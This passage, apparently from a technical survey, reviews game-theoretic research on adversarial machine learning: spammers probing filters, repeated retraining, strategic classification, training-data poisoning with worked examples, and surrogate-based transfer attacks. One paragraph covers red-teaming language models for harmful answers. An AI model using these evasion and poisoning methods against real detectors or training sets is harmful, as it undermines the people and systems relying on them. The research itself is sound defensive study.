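Even a large number of possible filters gives limited protection against a long campaign. A spammer without queries would need to put a hundred words in every message to cover the fifty filters imagined earlier, each of which has its own pair of words. A spammer with queries can add the pairs for 25 filters to its first test message, see whether it arrives, and keep halving the possibilities. This takes at most six tests and 98 added words in total. At a delivery value of 3, the spammer is certain to make a net gain, even counting the tests, in a campaign of more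 than 98 messages.

The length of the campaign matters only while the answers to the spammer's probes remain correct. With two filters and a delivery value of 3, the spammer would not profit from probing if the learner chose a new filter at random after every two campaign messages.

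## Repeated rounds against a learner that retrains

When a learner retrains, the attacker's knowledge of it can go out of date. Each attack also gives the learner more data it can train on.

### Good words that lose their value and regain it

The single-round game of Dalvi and colleagues ends once the learner has replied to the spammer's disguises. They also tested a repeated version, in which each round has three steps:

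1. The spammer has a naive Bayes model that imitates the previous round's filter. It works out the cheapest disguises against this model and applies them to its original spam.
2. The learner starts from the same naive Bayes model, predicts the disguises and classifies the new mail.
3. The spammer trains a new naive Bayes model on that mail, using the learner's decisions as labels. Both players start the next round from this model.

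After the first round, the real filter is no longer naive Bayes, so the spammer attacks an imitation of that filter. Dalvi and colleagues found that the imitation performed about as well as the real filter.

The test used the Ling-Spam collection and a spammer who could only add words. The adversary-aware filter beat naive Bayes in every round, but the players never reached an equilibrium, and the learner's average payoff alternated between two values.

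This happens because the spammer adds "good" words, those its model rates as most typical of legitimate mail. These words then appear in a lot of spam, so the next model no longer rates them as innocent and the spammer switches to other words. Once the first set disappears from spam, the model after that rates it as innocent again.

A similar cycle can occur with filters A and B. Suppose the learner starts with filter A and spammers add "meeting" and "agenda". After retraining on this mail, the learner stops relying on those words and moves to filter B. Spammers switch to "thesis" and "regards", and retraining brings back filter A. A spammer gets through every time if it always sees the current filter, but is always blocked if it sees only the previous one. A spammer who sees only the previous filter could still get through by noticing the pattern and using the words for the other filter.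 The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' test never looks for such a pattern.

That spammer sees the filter's decisions on all the test mail, including legitimate messages, whereas a real spammer with test accounts can check only its own messages. The learner is also unusually well informed, because it knows exactly which model the spammer is attacking. Dalvi and colleagues left open when repeated games converge and how players should learn if they don't know each other's costs.

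### When retraining settles down

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give conditions under which retraining does converge. They call a prediction "performative" if it changes the data it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that considers a borrower risky may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. A spam filter's predictions are also performative when spammers react to them.

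Let θ be the model's parameters and D(θ) the distribution of the data once that model is in use. In each round, the learner chooses the best model for the data that the last one produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over data z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if ε < γ/β, where the three numbers have the following meanings:

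- **Sensitivity, ε**, limits how strongly the data react to the model. For any two models, W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ ε‖θ − θ′‖. Here W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.
- **Smoothness, β**, limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes. If the parameters or the data change by one unit, the slope with respect to the parameters changes by at most β.
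- **Strong convexity, γ**, means that the loss curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount, like a bowl with no flat parts. A larger γ means a steeper bowl.

The proof compares the results of retraining from two different models. If G(θ) is the model that retraining produces from θ, then

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ (εβ/γ) ‖θ − θ′‖

Sensitivity (ε) limits how far the data move when the model changes, smoothness (β) limits how much that movement changes the gradient of the loss, and strong convexity (γ) limits how far the minimum then shifts. If εβ/γ is 0.5, each round of retraining at least halves the distance to the stable model.

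For example, suppose the learner chooses a single number θ to match a value y, with loss (y − θ)²/2. Then β and γ are both 1, so the theorem requires ε to be below 1. Attackers respond to a higher θ by lowering y.

| Attackers' response | ε | Values of θ in successive rounds |
|---|---|---|
| y = 4 − 0.5θ | 0.5 | 0, 4, 2, 3, 2.5, 2.75, … |
| y = 4 − θ | 1 | 0, 4, 0, 4, 0, 4, … |
| y = 4 − 1.5θ | 1.5 | 0, 4, −2, 7, −6.5, 13.75, … |

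In the first row θ approaches 8/3, in the second it alternates, and in the third it swings ever more widely.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the conditions doesn't hold. In one of their examples, y is 1 when θ is below 1/2 and 0 otherwise, so the learner switches between 1 and 0 forever. The spammers in Dalvi and colleagues' test can react just as abruptly, since a tiny change in the weights may put a different word at the top of their list and change many messages at once. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) proves convergence without a convex loss, but under a somewhat different assumption about how the data change in response to the model.

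Perdomo and colleagues also simulated a lender that repeatedly retrains a credit-scoring model, using real data on 18,357 people. Applicants could change three of the ten features, such as their number of open credit lines. Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when ε was large.

These applicants know a lot about the model, because each changes a feature by ε times that feature's weight in the model. More generally, D(θ) depends only on the current model, so people respond to it the same way whatever models came before. The theory has no separate term for what they know. Attackers who learned nothing about the model couldn't respond to changes in it, so they would add nothing to ε.

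A stable model is the best model for the data it produces, but another model might produce data that are easier to classify. The learner's best choice in a Stackelberg game is the model with the lowest loss after everyone has reacted. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this model and the stable one are close if the loss also changes only gradually with the data and ε is small compared with γ.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, retraining converges, but the stable model can be the worst one available. Suppose the loss is θ²/2 − θz and the data respond with z = 0.75θ, so that β and γ are 1 and ε is 0.75. A learner that starts at θ = 1 has a loss of −0.25. Retraining on z = 0.75 gives θ = 0.75, which would lower the loss if z stayed the same. But z falls to about 0.56, and the loss rises to −0.14. Further retraining takes θ towards 0, where the loss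 is 0, the highest possible value.

### Learning the attackers' costs from their replies

In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences*, Dong, Roth and colleagues study a learner that doesn't know what attackers want to send or how much changing it would hurt them. In each round, the learner commits to a linear classifier, and one sender arrives. A spammer sees the classifier and sends the version of its message that best balances the score against the harm of changing the message. An honest sender changes nothing. The learner then sees the message as sent and finds out whether it was spam, but never sees the spammer's original message or how much the changes hurt the spammer.

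The learner can't compute a Stackelberg equilibrium without those costs, so Dong and colleagues measure its performance by regret. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single classifier it could have used throughout. In their version, Stackelberg regret, senders would have responded to that other classifier:

Stackelberg regret = Σ ℓ(θₜ; replies to θₜ) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(θ; replies to θ)

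External regret, the more common measure, keeps the data as they were and asks how well another classifier would have done on them:

External regret = Σ ℓ(θₜ; replies to θₜ) − min over θ of Σ ℓ(θ; replies to θₜ)

Chen, Liu and Podimata (2019), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, show that a learner may be unable to keep both kinds of regret low. Their example has two classifiers, h and h′, with the following error rates.

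| | Senders reply to h | Senders reply to h′ |
|---|---|---|
| Learner uses h | 20% | 90% |
| Learner uses h′ | 5% | 25% |

Suppose the learner uses h for 1,000 rounds and makes about 200 mistakes. On the same messages, h′ would have made only about 50, so the external regret is about 150. But if the learner had used h′, senders would have adapted, and the learner would have made about 250 mistakes. So h was the better choice, and the learner's Stackelberg regret is zero.

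A learner that simply retrained on past mail would switch from h to h′, because h′ does better on replies to h. It would then keep h′, because h does much worse on replies to h′. In the terms of Perdomo and colleagues, h′ is stable, but h is the better choice.

Dong and colleagues find conditions under which the learner can make its average Stackelberg regret arbitrarily small given enough rounds. For example, if a spammer's cost grows with the square of the distance it moves its features, the learner's loss is a convex function of its weights, even after spammers respond. The learner can therefore try slightly different weights in successive rounds and move in the direction that seems to lower its loss.

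The learner gets more information from an honest message than from spam. An honest message would have been the same under any filter, so the learner can calculate how a small change in the weights would have affected its loss. A spammer would have sent a different message under a different filter, so the learner finds out only how the filter it used performed. The regret guarantee therefore improves as the share of spam falls.

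Chen and colleagues use a harsher loss, which counts only right and wrong answers, and their learner relies instead on knowing that a sender can move its features by at most δ. The original message must lie within δ of the one received, and any other version the sender could have sent must lie within 2δ of it. The learner therefore knows what any classifier would have decided if that classifier's boundary is more than 2δ from the received message.

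With a single feature and δ = 0.1, for instance, a message received at 0.6 could have arrived anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8 under a different threshold. The learner can therefore work out how any threshold below 0.4 or above 0.8 would have classified the message, although it tried only one. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, Grinder, uses this to divide the possible classifiers into ever smaller regions. Its regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average regret per round falls, but the bound also depends on how small the regions become.

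These learners start with little information, but the spammers see the exact current classifier in every round. An outsider would need access again after every update, which is plausible for a published admissions rule but not for a private spam filter. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) also considers senders who can't see the classifier and respond to an estimate of it.

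Chen and colleagues also assume that each spammer cares only about the current round, so none of them sends misleading messages now to weaken the filter in later rounds. This assumption makes sense if each spammer sends one message and leaves, but less so if a spammer runs a long campaign.

What the learner sees can also vary. *Strategic Classification under Unknown Personalized Manipulation* (2023) compares learners that see the original features before choosing a classifier, those that see them only afterwards, and those that see only the altered features. The last case is the hardest for the learner, and spam filters are usually in it.

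#### When a successful attack gives itself away

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2021) includes a repeated game in which the learner does not know which changes the attacker can make to an input. The attacker knows all of these changes and the current classifier. Whenever an attack succeeds, the learner sees the altered input, finds out its true label and can update the classifier.

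They measure the learner's success by the total number of successful attacks. Suppose the learner has 64 candidate classifiers and one of them resists every possible attack, but it doesn't know which. It can follow the candidates' majority vote. Whenever an attack succeeds, at least half of the remaining candidates were wrong, and the learner discards them. After at most six successful attacks, only the resistant classifier remains.

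Here the attacker succeeds only a few times, even though it has full knowledge of the classifier. But this result depends on the learner noticing each successful attack and finding out the right label. Montasser and colleagues suggest that this is realistic when a company can detect attacks in hindsight and update a model that runs on its own servers. A spam filter may get this information when users report spam, but it can't learn from attacks that nobody reports.

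### The slower player leads

Most of these models assume that attackers finish adapting before the learner moves again. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, let each side adapt at its own speed. They argue that the slower side is effectively the leader in a Stackelberg game, because the other side has time to respond fully to each of its moves.

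If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers should look for emails that get past it. But if the learner retrains every couple of hours and spammers change their emails once a week, an email that gets past the current filter may be useless the next day. Spammers should then choose the emails that will do best against the filter the learner trains in response.

A slow spammer therefore needs to know how the learner retrains, and knowing the current weights helps much less. Earlier games in which the attacker leads assume it can work out the learner's reply from the learner's payoffs. In Zrnic and colleagues' model, neither player knows the other's loss function, and attackers learn from experience which moves work well after the learner has reacted.

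Play provably approaches the equilibrium in which attackers lead if the learner is fast enough and the attackers' average performance approaches that of their best fixed choice. The proof applies as the number of rounds goes to infinity, but a spammer that adapts weekly gets only 52 rounds a year, and the learner's data, methods or goals may change in that time.

Both sides can be better off when the attackers lead. In one example, a learner predicts an outcome from applicants' features, and every applicant can shift their features by up to 2 units to raise the prediction. If the true relationship has strength 1, the formulas of Zrnic and colleagues give the following results.

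| | Learner leads | Applicants lead |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the applicants' shift | 2 | 1 |
| Learner's loss above unavoidable noise | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Average rise in the prediction | 0.40 | 0.50 |

When the learner leads, applicants take its formula as given and shift as far as they can. When the applicants lead, they know that a larger shift will make the learner put less weight on the features, so they stop at a shift of 1. The learner's formula has no constant term in this example, so it can't subtract the shift from every prediction.

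Zrnic and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression, where only applicants from the negative class change their features. In simulations with artificial data, both sides often did better when the applicants led. When the applicants could make only small changes, the order of moves made no difference.

Retraining quickly protects the learner by making attackers' old information useless. It can also give attackers a reason to hold back, but only if they understand that the learner will react.

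### How long a probe stays useful

The two-filter example shows how often a learner has to change to make probing unprofitable. Suppose the learner chooses between filters A and B at random after every k campaign messages, and the spammer knows when this happens. Each test message lowers the spammer's payoff by 2, as before, and each delivery raises it by 3.

The spammer has to probe again after each redraw. Each period between redraws is therefore like a campaign of k messages against a fixed filter and gives the spammer a payoff of k − 2, so probing is worthwhile only when k is above 2. In a campaign of 12 messages, the payoffs are as follows.

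| Messages between redraws, k | Tests needed | Total payoff from probing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | −12 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 12 | 1 | 10 |

The limit depends on v, the value of a delivery. When v is between 2 and 4, probing is worthwhile if k is above 2/(v − 2). At v = 2.5, for example, the filter has to stay the same for more than four messages. When v is above 4, a spammer who didn't probe would add all four words. Probing saves two words per message, so it is worthwhile whenever k is above 1.

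A spammer who doesn't realise that the filter changes can do worse than one who knows nothing about the filter. After a redraw, the words the spammer found earlier work only half the time, so the spammer loses 0.5 per message on average, while giving up would lose nothing.

The calculation assumes that the spammer can't tell whether its campaign messages arrive. If it can, the first message after a redraw can serve as the test. The spammer picks one pair of words, loses 0.5 on average on that message, and then gains 1 on each of the others. Its total is k − 1.5, so it profits even at k = 2, and the learner would have to redraw the filter for every message to prevent this.

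### Practising against a simulated attacker

A learner can also play repeated rounds against a simulated attacker before it faces a real one. Dasgupta and colleagues do this with the Bayesian game described earlier, in which the learner picks among several classifiers without knowing how strongly the attacker alters its inputs. The learner looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and updates its estimate of how common each strength of attack is. This is a form of self-play, in which a program improves by playing both sides of a game.

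The method was tested on Yelp reviews, which the classifiers labeled as positive or negative. The learner had three versions of the same neural network. One was trained only on clean reviews, and the other two were also trained on reviews with one or two altered characters. The table compares the accuracy of the most heavily trained version with that of a learner that used one of the paper's two methods for selecting moves to choose among all three.

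| Reviews | Most heavily trained version alone | Choice among three versions |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.0% | 93.2% |
| One alteration | 87.8% | 87.2% |
| Two alterations | 81.5% | 80.6% |
| Three alterations | 75.0% | 72.2% |

Choosing among the versions didn't improve accuracy, but it let the learner use versions with lower costs part of the time, and its payoff was higher after Dasgupta and colleagues subtracted those costs. In a separate test, the learner's estimate of the mix of attacks came close to the true mix after about six trials.

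The attacker in these experiments sees the probabilities with which the learner chooses a classifier, and it alters text using a model's gradients, which show how each character affects the loss. An outsider usually wouldn't have the deployed system's probabilities or gradients, though it could compute gradients on a surrogate. The tests also fix the mix of attack strengths in advance, so they don't measure how the learner would do against an attacker who changed that mix in response.

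Dasgupta and colleagues call the assumption that the learner reveals its classifier "rather limiting". They think it is more realistic to assume that an attacker could reverse-engineer the classifiers but would not know how often the learner uses each one. They suggest that the attacker could then build its own model of the learner over repeated rounds.

The same questions about access arise if a developer trains two language models against each other, one to write prompts that draw out harmful answers and the other to refuse. The attacking model can make as many attempts as the training budget allows, learn from a grader's score for every answer, and try prompts on each new version of the defender as soon as it exists. Someone who attacks the finished model through a public service sees its answers but not the grader's scores or the earlier versions, and may lose their account after too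 many suspicious prompts. Their one advantage over the attacking model is that the defender may stay the same for weeks after release, which gives them time to find prompts that never came up in training.

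## Attacks on the training data in theory

A poisoner has to predict what the learner will make of the altered data. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, write the poisoner's task as a bilevel program. Brückner and Scheffer used the same kind of nested problem for evasion, but here the attacker moves first:

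the attacker chooses the poisoned points P to maximise L(V, ŵ),

where ŵ minimises J(T ∪ P, w)

T is the clean training set, and J is the quantity that the learner minimises in training. The attacker scores the resulting model, ŵ, by its loss L on V, a separate sample of clean data. Each kind of knowledge has its own place in the program:

- The learning algorithm is the inner problem, which includes J.
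- The clean training set is T.
- The data distribution enters through V, which shows the attacker what errors the model will make on future inputs.
- The features determine what a poisoned point can look like.
- The trained parameters are a result of the program, so the attacker doesn't need them as an input.

An attacker who lacks either the training data or the learning algorithm can use a substitute. Muñoz-González and colleagues distinguish attackers who know the algorithm but must collect surrogate data from those who know the data but must train a surrogate learner. Both solve the optimization problem with the substitute, and the resulting poison may work less well on the real learner.

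### One poisoned record

In the earlier example of a detector that flags computers for sending too many emails, the learner records how many emails nine ordinary computers send in a day and flags any computer that sends more than twice the mean. The counts are 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13, so the mean is 9 and the threshold is 18. The attacker can add one record, z, and wants its malware to send 30 emails a day without being flagged.

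The inner problem is to find the number θ with the smallest total squared distance from the ten records. The solution is their mean:

θ̂ = (81 + z)/10

The attacker needs θ̂ to be at least 15. If it knows the nine clean counts, which sum to 81, it can solve (81 + z)/10 = 15 and submit a record of 69.

Now suppose the attacker knows only that daily counts are roughly normal, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3. It expects the nine counts to total 90, so it submits 60. The mean rises to only 14.1 and the threshold to 28.2, so the detector flags the malware. The total of nine counts has a standard deviation of 3√9 = 9, so the attacker has to submit about 75 to be 95% sure of success.

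A larger record is more likely to look suspicious. If the learner discards every record above 70, the less informed attacker does best to submit 70, which works when the clean counts total at least 80. This happens about 87% of the time. Seeing the counts wouldn't raise the success rate, because no permitted record works when the total is below 80. But an attacker who saw them could submit the smallest record that works, and give up when none does.

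Knowing the exact data matters less as the training set grows. With nine clean records, the poisoned record should exceed the mean by 50 emails, and the uncertainty of 9 is 18% of that. With 999, it should exceed the mean by 5,000 emails, and the uncertainty is about 95, or about 2%.

A mistake about the algorithm can be much worse for the attacker. If the learner used the median instead of the mean, adding a record of 69 would move the median from 9 to 9.5, and the threshold would be 19. No single record, not even one of a million, could raise the threshold further.

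### Attacks on a known learner

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm and the training data, and can draw more data from the same distribution. They call knowledge of the training data generally unrealistic, but say that an attacker could use a surrogate set and that their assumption gives a worst-case analysis. Their attack builds one poisoned point as follows:

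1. Copy an example from one class and give it the other class's label.
2. Train the SVM with this point included.
3. Work out which small change to the point would most increase the SVM's loss on the validation set, the V of the program above.
4. Make that change, retrain, and repeat until the loss stops rising.

The third step relies on the SVM's boundary moving smoothly when one training point changes slightly. This holds as long as no point switches between lying on the margin, violating it and lying safely beyond it. The attacker therefore has to take small steps and may end at a point that is only locally optimal.

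Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with training sets of 100 images. In the runs they show, one poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The poisoned image started as a copied and relabelled image, and it did more damage after the attack used knowledge of the learner to adjust it.

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, treat the attacker as a kind of teacher. In *Machine Teaching* (2015), Zhu defines machine teaching as finding the best training set for a given learning algorithm and target model. A teacher who knows how a student learns can choose a lesson that leads to the right idea, and an attacker can use the same method to teach a wrong one. The attacker changes the original data D₀ into D to minimise

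R(θ̂) + E(D, D₀), where θ̂ minimises the learner's objective on D

R measures how far the learned model is from what the attacker wants, and E measures the size of the changes. Mei and Zhu assume that the attacker fully knows the algorithm, which they call a strong assumption and a starting point. If the learner's objective is convex and the data can vary continuously, they can replace the inner problem with the equations that hold at its solution, then improve the attack step by step.

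For ordinary linear regression, they solve the problem exactly. Their example uses the number of days that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen in each year from 1900 to 2000. The fitted line falls by 0.1 days a year, and an attacker wants to hide this warming trend by changing the recorded numbers. The slope is

b = Σ (xᵢ − 1950) yᵢ / Σ (xᵢ − 1950)²

where xᵢ is the year, yᵢ is the number of frozen days, and the denominator is 85,850. The cheapest way to raise b to 0 depends on how the attacker measures its effort.

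| Measure of effort | Cheapest change | Total days changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared changes | Add 0.1 × (xᵢ − 1950) days to each year, from −5 in 1900 to +5 in 2000 | 255 |
| Sum of absolute changes | Add about 172 days to the year 2000 | 172 |

Neither change depends on how long the lake was frozen in any particular year, so the attacker needs only the years, the fitted slope and the ability to alter the records. Someone checking the records would easily notice 172 extra days, but might miss a change of at most 5 days a year.

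Methods that rely on a convex learner don't apply to neural networks. Muñoz-González and colleagues instead work backwards through the learner's parameter updates to find how each poisoned point affected the final model. This requires only that training changes the parameters smoothly, but the attacker has to simulate training, using either the real learner or a surrogate.

Mei and Zhu also warn that classifiers designed to resist evasion, such as the one by Globerson and Roweis, are not an appropriate defence against poisoning. These classifiers assume clean training data, and a learner that prepared for changes to data that were already poisoned would probably produce a poor model.

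### A bound on the damage

A defence that survives every known attack may still fail against a new one. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) therefore look for a limit on the damage any attack can do. In their game, the attacker sees n clean training points and the learner's algorithm, then adds εn points of its own. The learner discards every point outside a permitted set F and trains on the rest.

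They bound the learner's loss on new data in three steps:

1. The loss on new data is close to the loss on the clean training data. This requires enough clean data and a model that doesn't overfit.
2. The loss on the clean data is at most the loss on the clean and poisoned data together. This always holds, because losses are never negative.
3. Training on all the clean data gives nearly the same model as training on the clean points inside F. This requires that the filter doesn't remove clean points that matter.

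The worst case is then approximately at most

M = max over P in F of min over θ of (1/n) × the total loss of θ on the clean data and P

In M, the attacker moves first. Letting the learner move first can only raise the value, as in the earlier comparison of Stackelberg games, and it makes the problem much simpler. Once θ is fixed, the attacker should put all its points wherever the loss is highest. So for every θ,

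M ≤ average clean loss of θ + ε × highest loss of θ on any point in F

For example, if some model has an average loss of 0.05 on clean data and a loss of at most 2 anywhere in F, then an attacker who adds 3% poisoned data can raise M to at most 0.05 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.11. This limit also holds for attackers who know less, as in the minimax models of evasion.

Steinhardt and colleagues search for the θ with the lowest limit by repeatedly finding the worst point for the current model and adjusting the model to it. The points they find form an attack, which shows how close the limit is to what an attacker can achieve. On image data, this attack did more damage than one that adjusted points by following the gradient, as Biggio and colleagues and Mei and Zhu did. The gradient attack seemed to get stuck at local optima. Mei and Zhu had described their attack problem for SVMs as convex, which would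 have ruled this out, but they later told Steinhardt and colleagues that the description was incorrect.

The main tests used SVMs and a filter that discards points too far from the centre of their class. The learner is assumed to have the true centres in one version, and estimates them from the data, including the poisoned points, in the other. The table shows the results of the strongest attacks in each test.

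| Task | Centres | Poison added | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1 or 7 | True | 30% | 1% | at most 4% |
| Photographs of dogs or fish | True | 30% | 1% | at most 4% |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | True | 3% | 12% | 23% |
| Handwritten 1 or 7 | Estimated | 30% | 1% | 40% |
| Photographs of dogs or fish | Estimated | 30% | 1% | 22% |

With the true centres, the certified limits on the error rate were 7% for the digits and 10% for the photographs. The film reviews were easier to attack because their tens of thousands of features, many of them irrelevant, leave the attacker plenty of room inside F.

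When the learner estimates the centres, the poisoned points move them, and the filter keeps points it would otherwise have discarded. The attacker is fully informed in every row of the table. The large difference on the digits comes from what the learner knows and whether the attacker can influence that knowledge.

The limits apply only to convex losses, because with a non-convex loss an attacker might steer training towards a poor local solution. Computing them also requires the clean data, which a learner under attack wouldn't have. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore recommend using the method to compare defences at the design stage, not to guarantee the safety of a deployed system.

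### Attackers who are unsure how the learner learns

Poison designed for the wrong algorithm can fail, as the median example showed. In *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023) report a more realistic case with neural networks, in which poison designed for standard training and aimed at a specific test image has no effect on adversarial training. In their own attack, the attacker knows that the learner uses adversarial training but doesn't know the structure of its network.

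An attacker can also prepare for several algorithms at once. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) considers two learners who study records of a zero-sum game to learn how to play it. Each record lists both players' moves and the reward one player won from the other. The learners estimate the average reward for each pair of moves and compute a Nash equilibrium. The attacker alters the recorded rewards so that the learners settle on a pair of moves the attacker has chosen.

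The attacker doesn't know exactly how the learners turn records into estimates. It has a "theory of mind", the set of games it thinks the learners might estimate from the data. The attack is sure to work only if the moves the attacker wants the learners to play are the unique equilibrium of every game in this set.

Suppose the row player wants high rewards, the column player wants low ones, and the recorded averages are as follows.

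| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 5 | 9 |
| Bottom | 6 | 7 |

The attacker wants the learners to play top and left. The column player already prefers left when the row player chooses top, but the row player would switch to bottom to get 6 instead of 5. If the learners use plain averages, the attacker only has to lower the 6 to just below 5. But cautious learners might add or subtract a margin to allow for limited data. With a margin of up to 0.5, the row player might estimate top-left at 4.5 and bottom-left at 0.5 above its recorded average, so the attacker has to lower that average to just below 4, which is twice the change.

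Uncertainty similarly forces the spammer to make more changes, adding all four words to defeat both filters. Wu and colleagues show that if the set of possible estimates lets each one vary within a fixed range around the average, standard software can efficiently find an attack that requires only small changes to the rewards. The attack is guaranteed to work only if the set contains the learners' real estimates, so an attacker who is wrong about what the learners might estimate can still fail. The attacker also knows all the records and can change any of the rewards, so the model relaxes only the assumption that the attacker knows the learners' algorithm.

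### Data that arrive one at a time

An online learner updates its model after each new example, so the order of the data matters. Suppose the email detector starts with an estimate of θ = 10 and changes it to θ + 0.1(z − θ) after each record z. A poisoned record of 60 raises θ to 15. If five ordinary records of 10 follow, each removes a tenth of the remaining effect, and θ falls to about 13. For θ to be 15 after all six records, the attacker would have to submit about 95 instead of 60, which it can calculate only if it knows what will arrive later.

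*Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) assumes the attacker knows the whole data stream in advance, including its order, along with the learning algorithm, its settings and any defences. The attacker may change up to K examples, either to spoil the final model or to do as much damage as possible over the whole period. In experiments, attackers who took the order into account were much more effective than those who ignored it. Learners were more vulnerable when their update steps shrank quickly or when the attacker targeted only the final model.

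*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) also assumes the attacker knows the starting model, the data stream and the size of the update steps. It calls a defence strong if no attack can reach the attacker's target model, however many examples the attacker changes.

Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, remove the knowledge of the future. Their attacker knows the starting model and the update rule, and it sees each example just before the learner does. It doesn't know the later examples or the distribution they come from. At each step, it does the following:

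1. Estimate the distribution from the examples seen so far.
2. Plan a series of changes against an imagined future drawn from this estimate.
3. Make only the first change, then repeat the process when the next example arrives.

The attacker pays for each change and for each step at which the model isn't what it wants. The cost of one step is at most C, and each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1. Zhang and colleagues prove that not knowing the distribution raises the attacker's total cost by at most

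γCd/(1 − γ)²

where d is the total difference between the estimated and true probabilities. If the data can take only finitely many values, this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples the attacker has seen. Four times as many examples halve it.

The bound can be too loose to be useful. The total cost cannot exceed C/(1 − γ), which is 10C when γ = 0.9. The bound on the extra cost is then 90Cd, which is below that maximum only when d is below 1/9. With ten possible values, the paper's formula guarantees a d that small with 95% confidence only after about 1,700 examples. The experiments are more favourable to the attacker, and Zhang and colleagues report near-optimal attacks on both artificial and real data.

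They also describe a version based on reinforcement learning, in which the attacker learns by trial and error and doesn't need a formula for the update rule. They say this version also applies to black-box attacks. But the attacker still chooses each change by looking at the learner's current model, which a black-box attacker in the usual sense can't see.

### Reading the training set and writing to it

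"Access to the training data" can mean the ability to read the data or to change them, and an attacker may have either without the other. Someone who posts product reviews can add to a training set without seeing it, while someone who downloads a public data set can read every example but can't alter the learner's copy. The models in this section combine the two kinds of access in different ways.

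| Model | What the attacker can read | What the attacker can change |
|---|---|---|
| Biggio and colleagues | Whole training set, or a surrogate | Adds points and chooses their labels |
| Mei and Zhu | Whole training set | Existing features or, in the lake example, recorded outcomes |
| Steinhardt and colleagues | Whole clean training set | Adds a limited share of points |
| Wu and colleagues | All records | Recorded rewards |
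| Wang and Chaudhuri | Whole stream, including later examples | Up to K examples |
| Zhang and colleagues | Past and current examples | Every example as it arrives |

Zhang and colleagues thus assume an attacker who can see less than Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker but can change more. An attacker who can intercept every example before the learner receives it has probably broken into the system already. Steinhardt and colleagues let the attacker only add data, because many systems constantly collect new data from users, while changing the existing data would first require a break-in.

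Reading the training data can also be more valuable to an attacker who can replace a record. In the detector example, an attacker who adds a record needs a count of 69 to raise the mean to 15. One who replaces the lowest count, 5, needs only 59, while one who replaces the highest, 13, needs 67. An attacker who couldn't read the counts wouldn't know which one to replace.

An attacker who can add training examples may not control their labels. Biggio and colleagues note that a spam filter relies on its users to label messages, so an attacker who sends a message can't be sure of the label it will get. To teach such a filter that "pills" is an innocent word, a spammer would have to write messages about pills that recipients accept as legitimate mail. By contrast, Muñoz-González and colleagues describe an online malware detector, PDFRate, that lets users confirm or reject its verdicts, so a malicious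 user could submit false labels.

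## Experiments that withhold or restore the attacker's knowledge

Researchers can measure how much a piece of knowledge helps an attacker by running the same attack with and without it. Some experiments start with a fully informed attacker and remove access to something, such as the training data or part of the feature set. Others start with a defence that has stopped uninformed attackers, then give the attacker knowledge of how it works.

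### Substitutes for what the attacker can't see

An attacker who can't see the target can compute its attack on a surrogate and hope that it transfers. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) explains that the surrogate can be a different kind of model, as long as it solves the same classification problem and the attacker knows its parameters. Neural networks and logistic regression both made usable surrogates for every type of classifier in that paper except decision trees.

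The attackers in these early experiments had none of the learner's data, but they could choose inputs, ask the target to label them and train a surrogate on the answers. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) used 800 queries to train surrogates for models hosted by Amazon and Google, and the resulting attacks succeeded 96.19% of the time against the Amazon model and 88.94% against the Google model. The surrogates didn't have to be exact copies, and in one test a surrogate network agreed with the target network on 89.28% of labels, while a logistic regression surrogate agreed on 84.01%.

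In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) also denied the attacker any queries. Their attacker collects data, ideally from the same source as the learner's, picks a learning algorithm and trains a surrogate. In Biggio and Roli's notation it knows (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ), where a hat marks a substitute. The features X have no hat because the attacker still knows them. This assumption gives the attacker more help against a malware detector than against an image classifier, whose features are just pixels.

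They also worked out how much damage survives the transfer. Suppose that the attacker may move an input by a distance of ε, and moves it in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss fastest. Write ĝ for the gradient of the surrogate's loss and g for the gradient of the target's loss. If the target's loss is close to linear over this distance, it rises by about

ε ‖g‖ cos(angle between ĝ and g)

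An attacker who knew the target would move along g itself, so the cosine would be 1. For any other attacker, the cosine is the damage done as a fraction of what the informed attacker would do.

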